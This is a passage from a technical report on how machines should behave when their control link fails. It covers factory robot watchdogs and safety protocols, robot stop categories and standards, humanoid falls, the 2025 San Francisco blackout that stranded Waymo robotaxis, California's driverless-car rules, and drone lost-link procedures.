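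Cena, Scanzio and Valenzano (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks*, measured packet losses in a laboratory with dozens of other Wi-Fi networks nearby. On one weekday they sent a packet every 10 ms, without acknowledgements or retries, over a channel that lost about 1% of them. If losses were independent, the expected number of runs of four or more losses that day would be 0.08. They counted 169, or one every eight and a half minutes. The simple burst model, fitted to their loss rate and average burst length for that day, predicts about 35 such runs, which is much closer but still too low by a factor of nearly five.

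Other studies found similar errors. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (Sotoma and Madeira, 2003) extended the model of Chen and colleagues, which assumes independent heartbeats, to include the distribution of burst lengths. In simulations, the extended model did better than the original on bursty networks and about as well on others. *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how far a model fitted only to the loss rate and average burst length can be trusted. In one calculated example, the fitted model gave a 1.5% chance of a dangerously long silence during a task, while another channel with the same two averages had a 24% chance.

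They then tested 171 low-power radio links, using the shortest time limit for each link that kept the risk predicted by the model at 1% or less. The measured risk was above 1% on 55% of the links, and on the worst link it was 12 times the predicted risk. The model significantly overestimated the risk on a fifth of the links. An engineer who wants to know how often four heartbeats in a row will go missing should therefore count how often this happens on the actual link, over a period long enough to include some cases.

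Resending lost packets helps, but it turns losses into delays. In a plant with many welding robots, Cena and colleagues sent acknowledged packets over two Wi-Fi channels for six days. One channel delivered a packet more than 2.9 seconds late, and the longest delay on the other was 0.37 seconds. A watchdog with a 200 ms timeout would treat a heartbeat with either delay as lost.

Sending every packet on both channels and keeping the first copy to arrive worked much better. The longest delay in the plant fell below 62 ms. In the weekday laboratory test, the combined link never lost more than two packets in a row, so a four-miss watchdog would not have tripped. The benefit depends on the channels failing separately. Cena and colleagues found that a Linux service interrupted both channels at once to scan for networks, and that adapters 5 centimetres apart interfered with each other even on well-separated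 frequencies. A deliberate jammer could also cover both channels.

Sending heartbeats more often reduces false stops, but bursts of packet loss remove much of the gain because the extra heartbeats mostly fall into the same burst. With a heartbeat every 25 ms and eight misses allowed, detection still takes at most 200 ms, and at 10% independent loss a false stop would occur every 32 days instead of every nine minutes. In one of the laboratory tests, however, two packets sent 10 ms apart were roughly ten times as likely to be lost together as independence would predict.

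### Safety messages over an untrusted network

A network can lose messages, damage them, repeat them, deliver them in the wrong order or send them to the wrong robot. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61784-3 (2024) sets out these errors and the remedies for them. One approach is to design and assess every switch, cable and access point as safety equipment, which makes the network a "white channel". The more common approach treats the network as a "black channel" that may fail in any of these ways, and puts the checks in the devices at each end. A factory can then send safety messages over the same Wi-Fi network as ordinary data, such as stock lists.

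OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of one such protocol's specification, lists the checks that detect each error. The examples below are from the casting robot.

| Error | What it could do in the robot cell | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "stop" to "go" | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A faulty switch keeps sending the last "go" | Sequence number, time limit |
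| Incorrect sequence | An old "go" arrives after a newer "stop" | Sequence number |
| Loss | A "stop" never arrives | Sequence number, time limit |
| Unacceptable delay | A "stop" waits half a second in a queue | Time limit |
| Insertion | An extra "go" appears in the stream | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary data message passes for a safety message | Sequence number, sender's identity, checksum |
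| Wrong address | The arm receives a "go" meant for its neighbour | Sender's identity |

PROFIsafe, the protocol that PROFIBUS describes, combines the same four kinds of check. The sender and receiver each keep a 24-bit counter and include its value and the address in the checksum calculation, without transmitting the counter value itself. If the receiver expects message 501 and gets an undamaged copy of message 500, the checksums do not match and it rejects the message. A single alternating bit would be simpler, but switches can store messages, and a message from two cycles ago would have the expected bit and look new.

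The watchdog restarts only when the number has advanced. Otherwise, the faulty switch that keeps repeating "go" would also keep the watchdog from tripping, and the arm would keep moving after its controller had failed.

The checksum has to meet a numerical target. For safety integrity level 3, a demanding grade in the general standard IEC 61508, a complete safety function is allowed at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. PROFIsafe is allowed only 1% of that, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). The rest is for sensors, logic and motors.

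When a check fails, the device replaces the received values with fail-safe values. In PROFIsafe these are all zeros, which normally means no power. For machines that are safer running slowly, PROFIsafe has a separate signal that activates a different safe state. The OPC Foundation's protocol first discards the faulty message and repeats the request, and substitutes safe values only if errors occur too often.

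The limit on detected errors exists because a network that damages many messages will eventually damage one in a way the checksum misses. According to the OPC Foundation, the checksum misses at most four in ten billion faulty messages, and a safety function becomes practically unusable if errors occur more often than once in 6, 60 or 600 minutes, depending on the safety level. At one error in 600 minutes, an undetected error would occur less than once in 25 billion hours.

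These checks add to the delay that the watchdog has to tolerate. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, sent safety messages from a factory gateway to a controller over three kinds of network. With safety checks and full encryption, they measured these delays over 10,000 cycles each:

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms |
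| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms |

They conclude that private 5G suits safety functions better than Wi-Fi because its delays vary less, which allows a shorter watchdog. The advantage is small here, since a watchdog set just above the longest delay would be only 17 ms shorter on 5G, and a person walks less than 3 centimetres in that time. If each cycle lasted the sensor's 50 ms, the test ran for only about eight minutes per network, too short to show events that happen once a week. Neither wireless network could support the 30 ms watchdog of the handheld panels.

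These checks guard against faults, not attackers. A checksum follows a published formula, so someone with access to the network can alter a message and calculate a matching checksum. IEC 61784-3 does not cover security. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, would add cryptographic protection to safety messages, with stricter measures for more exposed machines. Beuster and colleagues found that the added computing time was negligible, but the longer messages reduced the number of devices that could share one track on their wireless sensor network. That number fell from eight to four with the safety checks, and to two with a code that authenticates each message.

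### Ways to stop a robot

Once the watchdog trips, the arm still has to stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three stop categories defined in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What the robot does | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Off |
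| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop on its planned path | On |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, since no software has to work after the power is cut. But the motors can no longer help slow the arm, and it may leave its path while the mechanical brakes engage. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from ABB's manual for an industrial robot, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors bring the arm to rest and the power is cut after about one second. This is the default for the robot's automatic stop. A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart and keeps the arm in position, but the motors stay powered and could move it if the control system failed.

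Engineers also distinguish stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, when something has already gone wrong. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* explains that an emergency stop must override every other function and be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. A safeguard such as the light curtain triggers a protective stop, which is part of ordinary work because people may walk into the cell many times a day. A protective stop can also be category 2 if the control system reliably monitors that the arm stays still.

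A lost link can trigger either an emergency stop or a protective stop. Losing the link to the handheld panels triggers an emergency stop because they carry the emergency stop button, which nobody can rely on without the link. For the casting robot, a protective stop would normally be enough.

Another safeguard covers technicians who work inside the fence, for example to teach the arm a new path. The technician holds a pendant, a portable control unit, with an enabling device on the back, usually a three-position switch. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may do either. Holding the switch in the middle works like an approval that the technician must keep giving, and the arm stops by default when that approval lapses.

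On a cabled pendant, releasing the switch opens a circuit. A wireless pendant has to send a message instead, and a "released" message could be lost. The pendant therefore has to keep sending "held" messages, and the robot has to stop when they cease. This again requires a watchdog, which delays the stop. A worker may also grab a wireless pendant that has a flat battery or is paired with a neighboring robot, and press a red button that does nothing to the arm in front of them, a risk that a cable avoids. Including the sender's identity in each safety message keeps the wrong pendant from controlling the arm, but workers can rely only on storage, lights and labels to know which pendant to grab.

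### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition in February 2025, replacing one from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO describes Part 2 as covering the application and the cell around the robot, from installation to decommissioning.

The new Part 1 is much more specific about safety functions, the parts of the control system on which people's safety depends. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 of them, while the 2011 edition required only a few. A designer of a halt rule can therefore no longer treat stopping as one general property, because each function needs its own trigger, response and level of reliability. The new edition also includes an earlier specification for robots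 that work alongside people without a fence.

Part 2 is three times as long as before. IDEC, which makes safety switches, lists new clauses on cybersecurity and on local and remote control, including the principle of a single point of control. This principle is meant to prevent anyone from starting the arm from an office while a technician stands beside it with a pendant.

Another new clause covers the "normal stop", such as one at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, explains that this stop has to be safe itself, for instance by not accidentally releasing a load. It should also discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

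ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* applies only to industrial robots. Its exclusions include undersea, military, space and surgical robots and remotely operated manipulators, although designers of these machines can use its principles. The standard would therefore not cover the underwater vehicle that clears fishing nets.

### When cutting the power does harm

A fenced arm with nothing in its gripper is safe without power, but if the casting robot holds its part with a vacuum cup or an electromagnet, it loses its grip when the power fails. A 10 kg casting that falls 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 metres per second with about 147 joules, enough to break a foot. The separation distance may not prevent this injury, because ISO 13855 deals with people reaching a hazard and excludes the risks of "gravity falls" (ISO, 2024).

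The usual solution is to make the grip fail-safe separately from the arm. A gripper closed by a spring and opened by power will hold the casting through a category 0 stop. A vacuum gripper can have a reserve tank and a valve that seals when the power fails, though it will eventually lose its hold if the seal leaks. The arm needs spring-applied brakes that release under power, or it would sink under its own weight. Cutting the power is a good halt rule here only because the gripper and brakes can hold without it.

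If a person is caught between the arm and the milling machine when the power goes, the same brakes lock the arm in place and the pressure on the person remains. A category 2 stop would leave power to back the arm away, but the robot cannot reliably choose the direction after its link has failed. It may not have the person's position, and moving the wrong way would make the injury worse. Rescuers therefore need a way to move the arm without its motors, such as a manual brake release. An arm with open brakes may drop onto the person unless somebody supports it first. Somebody nearby has to know how to free the person safely once the robot has stopped.

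Walking humanoid robots are the hardest to stop safely because they balance by constantly adjusting their joints and fall when power is removed. Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when they stand still, according to a report on humanoid standards by the engineering association IEEE (2025).

This rough calculation assumes a robot that is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 60 kg and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If it is leaning by 3 degrees when it loses power and falls like a stiff pole, it passes 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. The fall releases up to 530 joules, more than three times the energy of the casting, and the head can land 1.7 metres from the feet. A person standing 1.2 metres away would be outside the walking distance calculated for eight misses, but the falling robot could still hit them.

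A lost link need not make the robot fall, because the balance controller is on board. The robot can keep its power and stand still, or kneel and then switch off. Kneeling first fits the definition of a category 1 stop, although it would probably take longer than the one second that ABB's arm needs. Standing still under power resembles a category 2 stop, but a low battery or a shove could still make the robot fall later. Like the drone's flight home, both options need fail-operational parts, which here are the battery, joints and balance software. If the balance software has failed, a controlled stop may not be possible, and the designer can only soften the fall and keep people out of range.

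The emergency stop is harder to reconcile with balance. Someone who presses the button because the robot's hand is crushing a colleague needs the hand to release at once, not after the robot kneels. A designer could cut power to the arms immediately while the legs lower the body, but an arm that goes limp shifts the robot's weight. The designer has to choose based on a risk assessment for the particular robot and its work.

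No finished international safety standard covers this choice for industrial humanoids. When BSI, the British standards body, presented the proposal for one, it explained that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. Companies are already using industrial humanoids. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, an article on an automation news site, reports that users of two-legged robots must themselves bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

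According to ISO, the scope of the proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, includes legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies can still ask for large changes. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

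Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid in a shop or a home will need other rules. ISO also plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace, where questions such as the distance to the nearest workbench would belong.

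## Driverless cars: when stopping creates a hazard

A driverless car that stops can become an obstacle to the traffic behind it. At 25 mph, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop. At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 104 metres. A driver who rounds a blind bend and sees a stopped car 80 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at 25 mph but not at 65 mph. In a city, the greater danger may be to someone waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind the car.

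### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At level 4 the car must handle its own failures on the roads and in the weather it was built for, so the driver's seat can be empty.

The safe state for a driverless car is called the minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Stopping on a hard shoulder qualifies, and stopping in the middle lane of a motorway might too, if that is less risky than driving on with a broken sensor.

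The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pressed for four years to add such a floor to J3016. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also says he would class a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. A pausing car has not ended its trip, so its halt rule may never trigger a search for a better place to stop.

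### Remote driving and remote assistance

Under the California definitions, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal while the car's own software keeps driving. For example, the assistant might confirm that a junction is clear, and the software would then set the car's speed and path across it.

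When the link fails, a remotely driven car at 30 mph travels 13 metres for every second that the driver's picture is frozen. A car with remote assistance is unaffected at first, but the loss matters when the car reaches a situation in which it would have requested help, or when a firefighter needs someone at the company to move it.

On an ordinary day, most cars need little remote help, so it is hard to see how much such a fleet depends on its link. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, suggested after the San Francisco blackout that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know".

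### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Alphabet's Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The times below come from the electricity company PG&E, as reported by Smart Cities Dive; a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services; and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

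| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | A major outage begins; it peaks two hours later at about 130,000 customers |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
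| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant for a "confirmation check" before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company statement from three days later, says Waymo adopted these checks out of caution when its service was young. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars that got no reply waited as if they had been refused permission to cross.

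Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

The 1,593 figure counts stops, not cars, and Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The total also doesn't show how long each stop lasted beyond two minutes, which matters most to an ambulance crew. Waymo at first withheld the total. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets at a hearing on 9 January. The company released the number voluntarily three weeks later.

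The city's records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. They list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 43% more calls than usual, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls averaged five minutes, mostly on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

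Waymo could have stopped taking passengers sooner. According to testimony at a March 2026 city hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, the company let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, and PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but Waymo made the decision almost an hour after requests began to surge. By then, the cars it wanted to recall were stuck in traffic.

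### Overloaded staff or a lost network?

Before Waymo explained the backlog, several outside experts suspected a different cause. Axios reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks, and that specialists thought this had cut the cars off from their remote staff. Smith listed three possibilities, which he called speculation: a communications failure, cars that rejected the advice they received, and poor management of a queue too long for the staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

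In its two accounts, Waymo blames slow responses to a surge of requests and does not mention a loss of mobile service. The evidence mostly fits this explanation. A widespread network failure would probably have reduced the number of requests that got through, and the long waits on the hotline suggest that the company was short of staff.

Patchy coverage could still have made things worse, because a car keeps waiting if the answer to its request is lost, and any repeated request lengthens the queue. Finding out how often this happened would require Waymo's connection logs. People behind a stopped car cannot tell whether poor coverage or an overworked assistant is causing the delay. The remedies differ, however, because a second mobile network would not have reduced assistants' workload and extra assistants could not have answered a car they could not reach.

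### How the backlog grows

Such a queue can build up quickly. The figures in this example are illustrative, since Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Suppose 30 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they clear 60 a minute, and 90 a minute arrive during a blackout. The queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait ten minutes.

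More generally, if a requests arrive each minute and the staff clear c, the queue after t minutes is (a − c)t and a new request waits

(a − c)t / c.

With these figures, the wait reaches two minutes only four minutes into the surge, a wait long enough for the CPUC to count as a stoppage. If arrivals drop to 30 a minute after 20 minutes, the staff still need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

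The model exaggerates in one respect, because a waiting car does not reach the next junction and make another request. If a fleet of 829 cars produces 90 requests a minute while all of them are moving, each car makes a request about once every nine minutes. As cars stop, fewer requests arrive, until the rate falls to the 60 a minute that the staff can handle. The queue then levels off with about 276 cars, a third of the fleet, stationary at any moment, and each car waits about four and a half minutes.

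Other effects lengthen the delays, however. Staff take longer to judge a picture of a junction full of stopped cars than one of an empty junction. If each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30, they clear only 40 requests a minute. More than half the fleet is then stationary at once, and each stop lasts over 11 minutes. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car might still be unable to move after an assistant had answered its request, until a second car had its answer too.

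The blackout rate of 90 requests a minute needs at least 45 assistants, but the same 30 would be more than enough on a normal day. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, at unrelated times, about 13 requests arrive each minute. These keep seven assistants busy on average, and 15 would be enough more than 99% of the time. In normal conditions, a larger fleet needs fewer spare staff per car because random peaks even out.

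An approval rule sized for independent requests therefore fails when one event makes every car request approval at once. The same assumption of independence makes false stops in a factory look almost impossible, until a forklift blocks several heartbeats in a row. At the March hearing, Waymo said its remote assistance team had about 70 people, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put its national fleet at more than 2,500 cars in December, or about one assistant for every 36 cars if all 70 were on duty. That ratio could be generous for independent requests but would leave little spare capacity for a regional emergency.

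### Fewer questions instead of faster answers

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests for remote assistance. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The company also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals and a system for prioritizing problems.

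Marking a region is a form of advance approval. One person approves crossing dark junctions for every car in an area, so the queue never forms. But the message has to reach the cars while the link still works. If the blackout takes down the mobile network before anyone marks the region, the cars will keep requesting approval and get no reply. A useful backup would be for cars to infer the outage after passing several dark signals in a row.

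The approval also needs a cancelling condition that the car can detect by itself. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car would have been wrong to treat those as four-way stops.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a later case with a different cause, in which Waymo's cars idled in gridlock on 4 July 2026 until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours. Waiting for an answer is a safe default only while the car has enough charge to act on that answer.

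*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused jams on flooded streets in November. Before the next storms, Waymo suspended all San Francisco service from 4 am on 23 November, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Parking the fleet beforehand avoids both the queue and the search for a safe place to stop, but it also prevents some trips that would have gone well. It works for storms, which can be forecast, but not for a substation fire.

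### The Cruise cars

Other driverless cars blocked San Francisco's streets before Waymo's did. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars in the months before August 2023. Some involved groups of cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In June 2022, several Cruise cars stopped together and blocked a street for about two hours. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed crowds at a music festival for overloading the mobile network. That case was much closer to a true loss of the link than the blackout seems to have been.

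A crash on 2 October 2023 showed that pulling over, which had seemed the obvious remedy for these stalls, could be worse than staying put. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her, trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 7 mph. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving to the kerb would have been reasonable after a side impact.

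The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The agency found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The company later closed its robotaxi service.

The crash also led the CPUC to require more data. Teslarati's *California regulators add new reporting requirements for self-driving cars* describes new rules that cover stopped vehicles as well as collisions. Without these rules, Waymo might not have had a standard count of its stops to withhold or release in January 2026.

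### What the law requires when the link fails

California replaced its rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that each driverless car has a communication link for remote support. The company must monitor the link continuously, using a redundant network, and describe what its cars can do if the link fails or degrades. It must also describe how a car makes a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of its driving system, moving a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable".

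The rules therefore largely let the company decide how its cars respond to a lost link. The federal criteria for Wing's delivery drone are stricter and require an immediate, predetermined response. The flexibility makes sense because no single response suits both a motorway and a side street, but it also means much depends on how critically the DMV reviews the descriptions it receives.

Remote staff need a driving licence, and companies must train and certify them for each type of request they handle. Remote drivers also need a state permit and must meet stricter conditions on their driving record. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department aligned its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants with J3016 after the industry objected to an earlier draft. There is no fixed ratio of assistants to cars, but a company must explain how it decides how many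 people should be available. The section on remote assistants does not expressly require it to plan for a surge.

Since 1 July 2026, driverless car companies in California must certify that trained staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and that an official beside the car can reach them just as quickly through a voice device. Within two minutes of receiving an official's message, companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that a company whose cars violate such a restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended.

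The 30-second limit clearly addresses the case of the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone. But if the mobile network is down, the voice device may not work, the company's staff cannot move the car, and the order to leave an area may never arrive. A manual override would still let a firefighter move the car. The regulations qualify this feature with the words "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped", so a company could apparently comply without installing one.

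The DMV now collects reports of "vehicle immobilizations", but its definition may hide another problem. It covers only stops in an active lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. It excludes a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, gets its answer and drives away, and it would exclude more than 96% of the stops in the blackout. The CPUC's two-minute measure covers these stops, but San Francisco officials complain that confidentiality claims keep the detailed data from emergency planners.

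California may tighten its rules further. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A bill, SB 1246, which was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August 2026, would set emergency standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend stranded cars (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). Conklin, who lobbies for the state's cities, notes that existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene.

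The federal government has done less about this problem. Smith recalls that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended emergency plans and an analysis of transport resilience. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued after the blackout that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make companies keep backup staff for catastrophic failures. California also requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet federal vehicle safety standards or have an exemption, but those standards mainly concern the vehicle itself.

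A United Nations forum approved Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026. The regulation will count as adopted six months after formal notice to member countries unless they block it (United Nations, 2026), so it was still pending in early December. Its main requirements include an audited safety management system and continuous monitoring of cars on the road (UN News, 2026).

The drafts also change the vocabulary. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a companion UN text requires the car to reach this condition by itself if a person who should take over does not respond. "Mitigated" is arguably more accurate than "minimal" for a car stopped in a live lane, but it does not set the floor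 that Smith wants.

Britain assigns responsibility differently. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators who must detect and respond to problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside the car. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations, so what operators must do when a car loses its communication link will depend on those regulations.

### Stop, pull over or continue

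Stopping in place is the easiest response for a damaged car to carry out. The car needs brakes, but it doesn't need a free parking space, working side cameras or a correct understanding of what has just happened. Stopping is usually the right choice after a collision, because somebody may be under the car. But it causes problems for everyone behind, and these get worse as more cars stop together. A rule that always stops the car also makes it easy to block a street deliberately.

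Pulling over avoids most of the hazard of stopping in a traffic lane, and California's rules favour it where practicable. But the car must see well enough to change lanes and must find a gap, which may be impossible in a gridlocked city where hundreds of other robotaxis need the same kerb space. Pulling over can also worsen an injury if the car has misjudged what happened, as the Cruise crash showed.

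The case for letting a driverless car continue alone is strongest when only its communication link has failed. The car can still see and steer, so stopping it in traffic would create a hazard. It could finish the trip, or drive to the nearest suitable place and park, much as a delivery drone flies home. The argument weakens if the event that cut the link has also changed the roads. After an earthquake, the car might meet hazards its designers never tested it on, such as a collapsed bridge or a downed power line, and it couldn't ask a person for help. Officials also couldn't direct it away from an evacuation route.

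A sensible halt rule would therefore distinguish between these failures. After a possible collision with a person, the car should stay still. If a sensor is failing, it should go to the nearest safe stopping place it can reach, and if the link is lost, it should continue for a limited time or distance. A separate rule is needed for when the link works but nobody answers. The car could ask before it reaches the junction, wait at the kerb instead of the stop line, and after about a minute either turn away or cross as it would at a four-way stop.

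Whether crossing without an answer is acceptable depends on how often the assistants would have refused. Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not include that figure. If one crossing in 1,000 would be dangerous without a check, about seven in 7,000 unchecked crossings would be dangerous. The city would have to weigh those seven against a delayed ambulance and several hundred blocked junctions. If the assistants almost never refused, the checks added delay and very little safety.

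## Aircraft that lose their control link

Most aircraft cannot stop in the air and wait to be retrieved, as a driverless car can on the ground, so their halt rule is a short flight plan called a lost-link procedure. The aircraft follows it without human control until the link returns or the flight ends.

### From the first silence to the landing

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes such a plan for the Shadow, a US military surveillance aircraft. The crew load the plan before launch. When the link drops, a watchdog timer runs for 15 seconds. The aircraft then flies straight to its "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its mission altitude if that is lower, and circles there for up to an hour. If the link has not returned by then, the aircraft stops its engine to avoid damaging the parachute, then descends by parachute. The parachute works only between 500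 and 2,000 feet, so the holding altitude also keeps the aircraft low enough to use it.

In shared airspace, air traffic controllers also need to know when an aircraft has lost its link. The aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers air traffic radar with a four-digit code, can switch to 7400, the code for a lost link. It is separate from the control link and usually keeps working when the link fails. The pilot can also telephone the controller.

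Meanwhile the crew try to reconnect, for instance by changing antennas or moving to another control station. The aircraft can help by climbing, because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals. Over flat ground or sea, the longest possible range in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast on the ground, an aircraft at 25 metres has a range of 34 km, and one at 100 metres has a range of 54 km. But the climb may take it to a height that other aircraft are using, so the designers have to settle in advance how far it may go.

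Lost-link rules also have to define what counts as reconnecting. If the aircraft resumed its mission at the first message, an intermittent link could make it turn back and forth. It is safer to require, say, 30 seconds of steady contact and then an order from the pilot, much as an operator has to restart a factory robot after it halts.

The Shadow's crew have a separate procedure for losing two-way communications while they can still control the aircraft. They send it to the same holding point, but if communications do not return, they land it normally instead of using the parachute, which is for an aircraft that nobody can command.

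### What each response takes for granted

The Shadow's plan combines holding with ending the flight. Other aircraft continue their planned route, return home or land somewhere closer. Each response relies on facts that may have changed since take-off. The examples here use a small survey aircraft that cruises at 20 metres per second.

| Response | What it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
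| Continue the planned flight | A route that is still clear | A wildfire starts 6 km ahead after take-off. Five minutes after losing its link, the aircraft is among firefighting helicopters |
| Hold and wait | Spare fuel or battery | The aircraft has 50 minutes of battery and holds for 30. The flight home takes 25, so it comes down five minutes short |
| Return home | Enough energy, and a home that has not moved | The ship that launched it two hours ago has sailed on at 10 knots. The aircraft arrives over empty water, 37 km from the deck |
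| Land at a nearer site | A known position and clear ground | Without satellite navigation, a heading error of 5 degrees over 20 km puts it 1.7 km from the chosen field, in a village |
| End the flight at once | Empty ground below and downwind | A parachute falling at 5 metres per second from 2,000 feet takes two minutes to land. A wind of 10 metres per second carries it 1.2 km, onto a motorway |

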